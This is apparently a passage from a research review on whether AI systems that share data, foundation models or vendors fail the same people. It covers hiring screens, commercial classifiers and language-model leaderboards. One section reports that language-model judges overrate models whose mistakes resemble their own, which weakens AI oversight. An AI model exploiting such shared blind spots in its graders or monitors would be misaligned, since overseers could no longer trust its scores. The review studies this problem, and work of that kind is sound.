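Probing gave a higher H than fine-tuning for both images and text, as predicted. But the image models trained from scratch had the highest H, although they were the only ones that did not share a foundation model.

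The BitFit result also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. BitFit left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, so systems adapted with it share almost as many weights as systems adapted by probing, but its H was about the same as for full fine-tuning. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that counting shared weights is the wrong way to measure how much two systems have in common. This makes sense given how much BitFit improved BERT's accuracy on sentence inference.

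### Why training from scratch might increase H

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that sharing a foundation model is a complicated way of sharing data. The models trained from scratch learned only from CelebA, so both could pick up its quirks. For example, if celebrities in evening dress often wear jewellery, both models might learn to treat evening dress as a sign of jewellery, and both would then misclassify a woman in evening dress who wore none. The CLIP models had also learned from a much larger set of web images and captions, which may have made them less likely to rely on such quirks.

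This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. One could test it by training the networks from scratch on separate sets of photographs and seeing whether H fell, or by varying the amount of pretraining data. The models' accuracy is unlikely to explain the result, since networks trained from scratch usually make more mistakes, which would lower the highest H they could reach.

The models trained from scratch still shared a network design and a collection of training photographs, CelebA, so they were not really a control without sharing. The image experiment therefore compares sharing CelebA alone with sharing both CelebA and a foundation model, CLIP. A company choosing a supplier may want to know whether its system would share fewer failures with a competitor's if the two used different foundation models. Neither the image nor the text experiment included such a pair.

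The image results also call for caution because they rest on two closely related tasks and one foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues say their experiments on data are hard to compare with their experiments on models, because the data experiments used small models and simple tables, while the model experiments used large networks with images or text. They think a fuller explanation would have to consider differences between the pretraining, adaptation and test data.

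*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* comes closer to making the missing comparison. When two agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association between the agents' failures in all six comparisons. If the models differed, getting them from different companies made no further significant difference. However, the replacement model was also weaker, so the study can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a worse one.

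Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also studied models fine-tuned from the same foundation model, and concluded that sharing one increases the risk of correlated errors. But for these models they correlated average error over whole test sets. This correlation can be high because better foundation models give better results on several tasks. It doesn't show that the systems fail the same people, since two systems can each fail 10% of people with no one failed by both.

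### How later papers describe the findings

Later papers often cite *Picking on the Same Person* as if it had shown that shared foundation models homogenize outcomes. Cohen and colleagues say it supports the component-sharing hypothesis for foundation models as well as training data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* cites it for the broader claim that "monocultural deployments" can produce correlated errors. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites it as documenting that independently deployed models give the same individuals the same decision.

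None of the models in the 2022 experiments were deployed. Bommasani and colleagues trained or adapted all of them on public datasets, and measured shared mistakes rather than identical decisions. Their abstract reports "mixed results" for foundation models, and their conference poster says that sharing data homogenizes outcomes but that sharing models is "more complex".

The paper's wording may have contributed to the confusion. Its discussion section claims "considerable evidence that sharing leads to homogeneous outcomes" before adding that sharing is an incomplete explanation. The claim is fair for training data, where the fixed samples usually gave a higher H. For foundation models, the evidence shows that the adaptation method affects H, but not that sharing the model raises it.

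## Shared failures in deployed systems and in decisions about people

Commercial systems and real job applications are closer to what people face than the experiments in *Picking on the Same Person*. Researchers can study them to test whether failures coincide more often than they would by chance, but it is harder to find out why, because companies rarely disclose what is inside their systems.

### Three commercial systems for each task

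Toups and colleagues used data from an earlier audit that tested commercial systems on the same items in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The audit covered three tasks: judging whether a text is favourable, naming the emotion on a face and recognising spoken commands. It tested three systems for each task, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and used eleven datasets in all.

They arranged the results in what they call a failure matrix, the same kind of table that H is calculated from, but with a row for each test item. They then compared the systemic failure rate with the rate expected if the systems failed independently.

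One dataset, DIGIT, has about 2,000 recordings of spoken digits. If the three systems failed independently, the share that all three got wrong would be the product of their error rates:

0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7%

If the three systems' errors were independent, all three would be expected to be wrong on about 53 recordings, but they were all wrong on about 258, or 12.9%. Independence also predicts that all three would be correct on 30.6% of the recordings, and the actual share was higher. On all eleven datasets, the three systems were either all correct or all wrong more often than independence predicts.

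Buying a different voice assistant helps someone whose current one doesn't understand them less than you would expect from the error rates. Across the datasets, a mistake by the most accurate system raised the probability of a systemic failure by about 37 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the least accurate system. The increase was smaller for the least accurate system because it made many mistakes that the others avoided.

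### Updates that leave shared failures in place

An update to one system could help most by correcting items that every other system gets wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, the error rate of Amazon's system fell by 2.5 points on WAIMAI, a set of 12,000 Chinese takeaway reviews. Before the update, 36.7% of its mistakes were on reviews that Baidu's and Google's systems also got wrong, but only 78 of its corrections (11.6%) were on those reviews. The update also introduced 78 new mistakes on reviews that both other systems already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not fall.

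Toups and colleagues found the same tendency in the other improvements they studied. On average, 27% of the mistakes a system could have corrected were on items that the other two systems also got wrong, but only about 10% of the mistakes it did correct were on such items.

One likely reason is that some items are hard for any system. To see how much this could explain, Toups and colleagues used a simple model in which a share α of the items are hard. A system that fails a share f of all items fails (1 + Δ)f of the hard ones and

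(1 − αΔ / (1 − α)) f

of the easy ones. Within each group, the systems fail independently.

Suppose three systems each fail 20% of items, a quarter of the items are hard, and Δ is 2. Each system then fails 60% of the hard items and 6.7% of the easy ones. All three fail together on 5.4% of items, compared with 0.8% if every item were equally hard. This makes shared failures almost seven times as frequent, even if the systems share no components.

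To fit the real results, 20% to 30% of the items usually had to be two to five times as hard as the average item. Toups and colleagues consider these values quite extreme. They also found more shared failures than chance predicts on face pictures that all ten human labellers agreed about. However, a good fit wouldn't show whether the items are hard in themselves or hard only for systems built in similar ways. Toups and colleagues suspect that shared data or models are part of the explanation, but they knew too little about the commercial systems to test this.

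### Skin lesions and second opinions

Toups and colleagues also looked at 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result showing whether the lesion was malignant. Two machine learning models and two dermatologists had judged every photograph.

For patients with dark skin, both models were wrong about the same case 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent, compared with 1.5 points less often for patients with light skin. A second model would therefore have been a less useful check on the first for patients with dark skin. The overlap between the dermatologists' mistakes did not vary significantly with skin tone.

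The second dermatologist was not necessarily a better check than the second model, because the dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did for every skin tone. Shared failure is therefore not unique to machines. The numbers are also small. The three skin-tone groups average about 219 photographs each, and 8.2% of that is 18 photographs.

Difficulty seems to matter here too. On the 356 photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together about as often as chance predicts. On the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong, the models' results coincided more often than chance predicts. The models were also both right more often than expected on these, which difficulty alone doesn't explain.

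### One vendor for 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions about people, using records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. The records covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications did not get a recommendation.

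Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection. This is reasonable because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly read them all. But the data did not show what the employers decided.

These are small models trained on game data, not foundation models, so the study is evidence about employers sharing a vendor's games, features and database. It does not show what happens when employers adapt the same foundation model.

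Bommasani and colleagues found 42 classifiers that served more than one employer. Anyone who applied to two employers with the same classifier would get the same score from both, but few people did this. More often, the classifiers differed but used the same game results, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against a person in every application that used pymetrics during that time.

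Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every application had the average 41.8% chance of rejection and the decisions were independent, the figure would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, with a separate rejection rate for each position. They found more systemic rejection than this baseline predicts, whatever the number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

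That 4% is only about 21 people, because about 84% of applicants applied to only one position and just 522 applied to exactly ten. People also tend to stop applying once they find a job, so those who apply ten times may include more people with low scores. The study had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

### Racial disparities hidden by averages

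Shared rejection can also affect groups. American regulators may investigate an employer if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the threshold.

But the rule is meant for individual jobs, and this average across many employers hid disparities at some positions. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions fell below the threshold, and those positions received 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants.

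These figures cover only the 40% or so of applicants who reported their race. pymetrics also tries to remove bias from each classifier before using it, and the games contain no names or other obvious clues to race.

### Testing applicants on jobs they never applied for

The researchers wanted to know whether the people with no recommendations could have succeeded by applying elsewhere. This would be almost impossible to find out with human recruiters, but a pymetrics classifier always gives the same score to the same game results, so the researchers could ask the company to run a simulation. The company calculated how each of 495 classifiers would have judged 1,000 random applicants, and results were available for 939 of them.

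None of them got a rejection from every classifier. The person with the fewest recommendations still had 52, or about 11%. However, nobody applies for 495 jobs. If that person applied to ten positions with classifiers chosen at random, the chance of getting no recommendation would be

(1 − 52/495)¹⁰ ≈ 33%

For someone with the average recommendation rate of 58.2%, the chance of getting no recommendation would be about 0.02%. The independence baseline gives every applicant the same chance at a given position. If some people do worse than others at most positions, more people will get no recommendation than the baseline predicts, even if no classifier is a copy of another.

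Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic job search. For each person, they listed the classifiers that had judged that person, then added every classifier that had at least one applicant in common with those. This raised the average number of classifiers per person from 1.23 to 145. They then simulated applications by drawing classifiers at random from each person's list. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

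The exact figure of 25 is uncertain, since 0.1% of 939 is less than one person. But the simulation has an advantage over the real records because its applicants don't stop applying when they find a job, so the extra rejections can't be due to low scorers applying more often.

### An earlier study without a single vendor

Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know whether applicants also face systemic rejection when employers don't share a vendor. They reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of these companies probably used screening software, but not all from the same vendor.

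The original experiment had no repeat applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as coming from one person if they shared a name and traits such as gender, age group and club membership. The share of these constructed applicants who never heard back was close to what would be expected if outcomes were independent. Among those with two applications, 58.2% never heard back, compared with an expected 57.7%. Among those with fifteen, 1.9% never heard back, compared with an expected 1.6%. Over all the data, the difference was not statistically significant.

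Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejection in the pymetrics data may therefore be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Kline and colleagues made their applications about equally attractive apart from the traits they were studying, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in experience and education, and unrelated employers might well reject the same people. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director level.

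A better comparison would follow real people who applied both to employers that share a vendor and to employers that don't. This would need data from several vendors, and Bommasani and colleagues knew of no practical way to get it.

### Language models judging the same people

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) considers two opposite worries about a future in which many institutions use language models to make decisions. One is that the models will all reject the same people. The other, called multiplicity, is that equally accurate models will disagree so often that a person's result depends on which model an institution happened to choose.

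Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. The set included leading commercial models and open models with between 1 billion and 141 billion weights. The models resembled each other, but people rarely failed to receive a favourable prediction from at least one of them.

Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions. Two companies using the same model could therefore reach different decisions about some people just because they worded or arranged their prompts differently. For an income task, for example, the accompanying code, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, has settings that control the order of details such as age, schooling and occupation, and whether they appear as a bulleted list.

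These tasks used survey data, including census and health surveys. They test how language models might treat people, but no bank or employer acted on the predictions.

A more recent and less reassuring study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), gave ten open language models from different developers a job advertisement and two invented applicants, and asked which one to call for interview. It varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. Each model made every choice 20 times, with the order of the applicants reversed halfway through in case it mattered.

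Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. They tested each model before and after the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the pretrained versions and 17.3% for the assistants.

Some exclusion would occur by chance. If each assistant were equally likely to favour either applicant and the assistants were independent, at least nine of the ten would reject a given applicant in 11 of 1,024 cases, or 1.1%. If the assistants always agreed, they would all reject that applicant half the time. The assistants therefore agreed much more than they would by chance, but far from completely.

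Much of the increase after further training seems to come from better judgement of applicants. Measures of how well applicants' skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the assistants' choices, compared with 9.3% for the pretrained versions. As models get better at identifying the stronger applicant, they agree more and reject the weaker one more consistently.

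This doesn't explain the differences between demographic groups, because Bone and colleagues changed only the name and graduation year. The assistants' exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age made the largest difference, with an average rate of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Further training strengthened the preference for younger applicants in eight of the ten models.

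The exclusion rate does not estimate how many people would be unable to find work, because all ten models compared each applicant with the same rival. An applicant paired with a very strong candidate would lose all ten comparisons. In a real job search, that applicant would face different competitors for each job.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from who does the judging and what counts as a shared failure:

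| Study | Who judges each person or item | What counts as a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Toups and colleagues, commercial systems | Three rival systems | All three are wrong |
| Bommasani and colleagues, real applications | Classifiers from one vendor, for the jobs the person applied to | No recommendation |
| Bommasani and colleagues, full simulation | 495 classifiers from one vendor | No recommendation |
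| Gorecki and Hardt | Language models of similar accuracy | Every model judges the person unfavourably |
| Bone and colleagues | Ten language models from different developers | At least nine favour the rival |

Unanimous failure becomes less likely as the number of systems grows. Suppose each system independently has a 90% chance of rejecting a certain person. Three systems would all reject that person 73% of the time, ten would 35% of the time, and 50 only 0.5% of the time. Finding that dozens of models rarely all reject someone is therefore compatible with finding that three systems often do. A rule that allows one exception, like the one Bone and colleagues used, also gives a higher rate of shared failure than a rule that allows none.

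The choice of models matters as well as their number. According to socialfoundations, Gorecki and Hardt selected models whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best. The commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied sometimes differed much more in accuracy, as on DIGIT.

The meaning of "independent" also varies. Toups and colleagues assume that every item is equally hard for a given system, and Bommasani and colleagues assume that everyone who applies for a position has the same chance. Neither assumption is realistic, but both have a practical justification. Toups and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on who or what is attempting the item, so correcting for it could remove the similarity that researchers want to measure.

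Even with a fixed definition of independence, the result depends on which items are in the test. Jo and colleagues show that conclusions about monoculture are sensitive to the set of models and questions, and recommend checking them under several assumptions. If two systems each fail 20% of 1,000 difficult items, independently, so that both fail 40, then H is 1. Adding 1,000 easy items that both systems get right lowers each system's failure rate to 10%. Under independence, we would then expect 20 shared failures among the 2,000 items, but there are still 40, so H doubles to 2 although neither system has changed.

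In the hiring study's real applications, people chose where to apply, often for similar jobs, and most were judged by only one pymetrics classifier. In the other studies, every system judged every person or item. When the hiring study's simulation sent everyone to all 495 classifiers, everyone got at least one recommendation, which is close to what Gorecki and Hardt found for language models. The people in the hiring records with no recommendation would probably have got one if they had applied elsewhere.

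## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same questions, so researchers can compare far more language models than hiring programs or voice assistants. Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similarity between the models, because the questions could cause some of it.

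### Why raw agreement misleads

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models that are each right half the time match on only 50%, so the accurate pair looks much more alike even though the models in both pairs are unrelated.

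Looking only at the questions that both models get wrong avoids this problem. Error agreement is

(questions on which both give the same wrong answer) / (questions on which both are wrong)

If both models miss the same 200 questions and choose the same wrong option on 90 of them, their error agreement is 0.45. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would have an error agreement of 1/3 on questions with four options and 1/9 on questions with ten.

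### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error agreement on two leaderboards, one from Hugging Face and one from Stanford, called HELM. They then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, to find out which pairs of models agree most:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
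|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Error agreement expected from random choice | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Average error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +0.08 | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +0.05 | +0.14 |

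Some of the closest pairs are easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a text model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87%, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The match could come from an undisclosed connection or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

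On HELM, how much two models agreed on their mistakes depended several times more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. A buyer who tries to avoid shared mistakes by choosing the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two models that agree on their mistakes more than average.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also suggests that choosing a different family of models gives limited protection. It measures how often two models both accept a false claim, which depends on their error rates p₁ and p₂ and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

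share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average for models from the same family with one type of probe, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. If the correlation is 0.26, the average for models from different families, the share is 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% would do more, lowering the share to 6.8% even at the higher correlation. In the actual data, the share with this probe was 9.8% for same-family pairs and only slightly lower, 8.9%, for mixed pairs. With another probe, it was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Some families that appeared only in mixed pairs had less accurate models, but mixing families still had little or no benefit when those families were left out.

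### A measure that uses probabilities

Error agreement ignores how confident a model was. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed CAPA, a measure that includes confidence. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement their accuracy alone would predict.

For each question, a model gives every option o a probability. The observed agreement is the chance that both models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over N questions:

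c_obs = (1/N) Σ Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

The inner sum is over the options and the outer sum is over the questions. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ, although both models are almost equally unsure. CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time.

The expected agreement depends on p̄₁ and p̄₂, the average probabilities that the models give to the right answers. For questions with k options, it is

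c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

If the number of options varies, 1/(k − 1) becomes an average over the questions. CAPA is then

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models assign average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 to the correct answer on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. If their observed agreement is 0.70, CAPA is 0.12 / 0.42, or 0.29. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as expected from their accuracy, and negative when they agree less often.

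Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Like Kim and colleagues, they found an effect of accuracy that shared developers can't explain.

### Models that judge or train other models

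Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Mistakes that the two models share can inflate these grades. Suppose a judge marks an answer right whenever it would have given the same answer. On 100 questions, the judge is right on 80 and the other model on 60, including 55 that both get right. Both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of those 15, the judge gives the model 55 + 5 = 60 marks, which matches its true score. If they agree on 60% of them, the judge gives it 55 + 9 = 64 marks, which is 4 too many.

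Kim and colleagues tested judges of this type on the leaderboard data. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some of them overrated models from their own company by a particularly large amount. They underrated more accurate models, because they can't give credit for a right answer to a question they would have got wrong themselves.

In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%). Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to be similar to good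 judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. Excluding a judge's own answers from a leaderboard is therefore not enough to make its scores fair.

The similarity of two models' mistakes also affects how much one can learn from the other. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from answers written by a smaller one. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, although the smaller ones had started only 4.1 points more accurate. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

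A model can evidently learn from a weaker one that knows different things. The smaller model correctly answered some test questions that the larger model would have missed even after training on correct answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, the larger models got 42% of these questions right. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, none of these results prove that similarity is the cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

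### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models from five companies rate how well 60 real CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate employers who all advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, the share of applicants with no interview would be

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

When each simulated employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants (about 12 of the 60 CVs) got no interview, though some of them may have been a poor fit for the job. If all the employers had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same 25% of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the number of applicants who got no interview, but independent decisions would have reduced it much more.

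*Monoculture or Multiplicity* reports that people almost always get a favourable prediction from at least one of 50 models. The simulation is a harsher test because every employer must reject three quarters of the applicants, however good they are.

An applicant left out of every interview list can still get a job, because employers move down their lists of applicants until they fill their vacancies. In a second simulation, 30 employers hired one person each from the 60 applicants, so 30 people got jobs whichever models the employers used. The people hired were most likely to get an employer they preferred when all the employers used the same model, because the same applicants were popular with every employer and could choose between them. Employers were best at hiring the applicants with the highest scores from human raters when each employer used one of five recent models, each from a different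 company. These models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection of models, but the models were also more accurate.

Applicants also gained less from applying widely when employers shared a model. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to be hired if decisions were random, but only about twice as likely if all the employers used the same model.

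### Why models with different weights might converge

Most of these models have different weights, so they can't have inherited their mistakes from one base model the way fine-tuned copies can. Researchers have proposed several other explanations but have so far tested them only indirectly.

Large language models may make the same mistakes because they all learn from much of the same public web, so they can pick up the same misconceptions and miss the same facts. Developers may also train a model on answers written by a rival's model, which would pass on that model's mistakes directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests both as reasons why the 38 models it studied varied so little.

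Similar training methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that this training makes models more alike. Sharing the Transformer design could also contribute, but their preliminary results suggest that switching to another design, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

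Models may also represent text in similar ways internally. Kim and colleagues cite research by Jha and colleagues showing that one model's embeddings can be translated into another's, and research by Wolfram and Schein that found similar features at similar depths in different networks. Goel and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues' finding that representations become more alike as models improve. If two models place the same sentences close together, they are likely to confuse the same things. Similar representations could therefore explain how shared data leads to shared mistakes, but not why the representations converge.

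### Some wrong answers are more tempting than others

The random level in Kim and colleagues' comparison assumes that every wrong option is equally attractive, which is rarely true of an exam question. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and any model that gets it wrong has an 80% chance of choosing the first and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. Two independent models that are both wrong will agree with probability

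0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

This is twice the random level of 0.33, with no connection between the models.

Models can also favour certain positions in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects a flat baseline of 1/3 for this reason. It instead shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any preference for a particular letter, and uses how often the shuffled answers match as the baseline. In one question it describes, all four models answered D, but the official answer was B. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

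Errors in the answer key could make accurate models look more alike. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 30 questions, and two models both give the true answer to all of them. If the models are also both wrong on 300 other questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, their error agreement is (100 + 30) / 330, or 0.39. If two better models are both wrong on only 30 other questions and agree at the same rate, their error agreement is (10 + 30) / 60, or 0.67, although they are no more alike on the questions with correct keys. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that accurate models may prefer wrong options that are closer to being right.

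Even so, models that get the same question wrong don't always choose the same wrong option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The share that actually did varied from question to question, spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

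In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked more directly for shared gaps in knowledge. If several questions depend on the same fact, a model should tend to get them all right or all wrong. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was instead a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right under every rotation of the options, the remaining pattern was barely significant. It seemed to come from two pairs of near-identical models and the same small model.

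Tieman and Markou accounted for tempting wrong options by estimating a separate baseline for each question. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question would match. They also counted every question that at least one of the two models got wrong. If at least one model is wrong on 300 questions, both are wrong on 100, and they give the same wrong answer to 60, error agreement is 0.60. But they give the same wrong answer to only 20% of the 300 questions. On the other 80% their answers differ, so comparing them would show that at least one is wrong.

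Their main question was whether the way models write can predict which pairs share mistakes. They compressed the models' replies to open-ended prompts, first separately and then in pairs. If C is the size of a compressed text, the distance between replies x and y is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two replies that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. The distance is smaller when the replies share more patterns. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that reply length and character frequencies could explain.

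Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and about half as strong when they measured meaning with better embedding models. Differences in meaning alone hardly predicted shared mistakes, so the embedding similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured in open-ended answers is a poor predictor of whether two models will fail on the same questions.

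### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo and colleagues argue that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on the null model, which defines what counts as independence. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both used baselines that treat all questions alike.

This matters because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two independent models each get 95% of easy questions right and 55% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Their results match when both are right or both are wrong:

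- On easy questions, this happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time.
- On hard questions, it happens 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time.
- On the whole test, it happens 70.5% of the time.

Each model's average accuracy is 75%, so a null model based on accuracy alone predicts a match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The 8-point difference comes entirely from the mix of questions, though it could be mistaken for similarity between the models.

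To account for question difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each model's probability of getting each question right. The residual is the actual result, 1 or 0, minus this probability. Excess correlation is the correlation between two models' residuals over all the questions. A shared failure is strong evidence of similarity if both models had a 90% chance of success, which gives residuals of −0.9, but weak evidence if both had a 20% chance, which gives residuals of −0.2.

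Jo and colleagues applied this to 72 models on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the null model could also account for some wrong options being tempting. When they assumed that every item was equally difficult, they found strong correlations, much as the earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations were much lower on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

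### A null model can explain too much

A more detailed null model leaves less agreement to explain, and Jo and colleagues prove that a detailed enough one can account for any pattern of results. With two models, for example, a null model could sort the questions into four types: both right, both wrong, only the first model right, and only the second model right. Within each type the results are fixed, so the models count as independent. With m models, at most 2ᵐ types are needed. Even two identical copies of a model would show no similarity under such a null model.

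They also show this effect in practice by giving each model up to 64 separate abilities instead of one. The remaining correlations on both leaderboards shrank towards zero as the number of abilities grew. Small correlations under a very flexible null model are therefore not good evidence that models are independent.

### Why similarity is hard to see in a uniform group

Item response theory has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own results. If a test includes only three copies of the same model, all three succeed or all three fail on each question. The analysis can fit these results perfectly by treating some questions as very easy and the others as very hard, so it finds no excess correlation.

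Jo and colleagues observed nearly the same thing with real models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the correlations between them looked like noise. As they added models from other developers, similarities among the OpenAI models appeared, because some of the added models got questions right that the OpenAI models all missed.

They repeated the test with 57 simpler models that predicted people's incomes. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity appeared after the researchers added other types of model, and then 25 artificial ones with independent results.

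A theorem in the paper gives a general limit on the range of estimates that fit the data almost equally well. This range is at most proportional to 1/√h, where h measures how varied the models and questions are. Quadrupling h therefore halves the limit on this uncertainty.

The low correlations on HELM could therefore mean that the models are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are so alike that their shared weaknesses look like difficult questions. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right. Even when they allowed for two abilities, the HELM models varied mainly along a single dimension that closely followed overall accuracy, much like the general factor in benchmark scores.

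The Hugging Face models instead formed two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families but not differences in accuracy or in skill at particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard contains some monoculture. However, many of its models are adapted from the same few base models, so the clusters are better evidence that related models resemble each other than that unrelated ones have converged.

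### Whether difficulty belongs to the question

Controlling for difficulty makes sense if some questions would be hard for anyone, but difficulty is largely "in the eye of the beholder", as Toups and colleagues put it. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice and still make an image classifier get it wrong. Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the faces that all three commercial systems misread. Such cases may be hard only for systems built or trained in similar ways.

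The results with OpenAI's models support this point, since the analysis estimated difficulty only for those models. Jo and colleagues accept that difficulty exists only relative to a set of models and questions, so they disagree with Toups and colleagues less than it first seems. They differ mostly on what a measurement should count as similarity.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain why more accurate models are more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause. This check doesn't show how much of the overall agreement comes from difficulty, because the trend could be real even if the baseline were too low for every pair of models.

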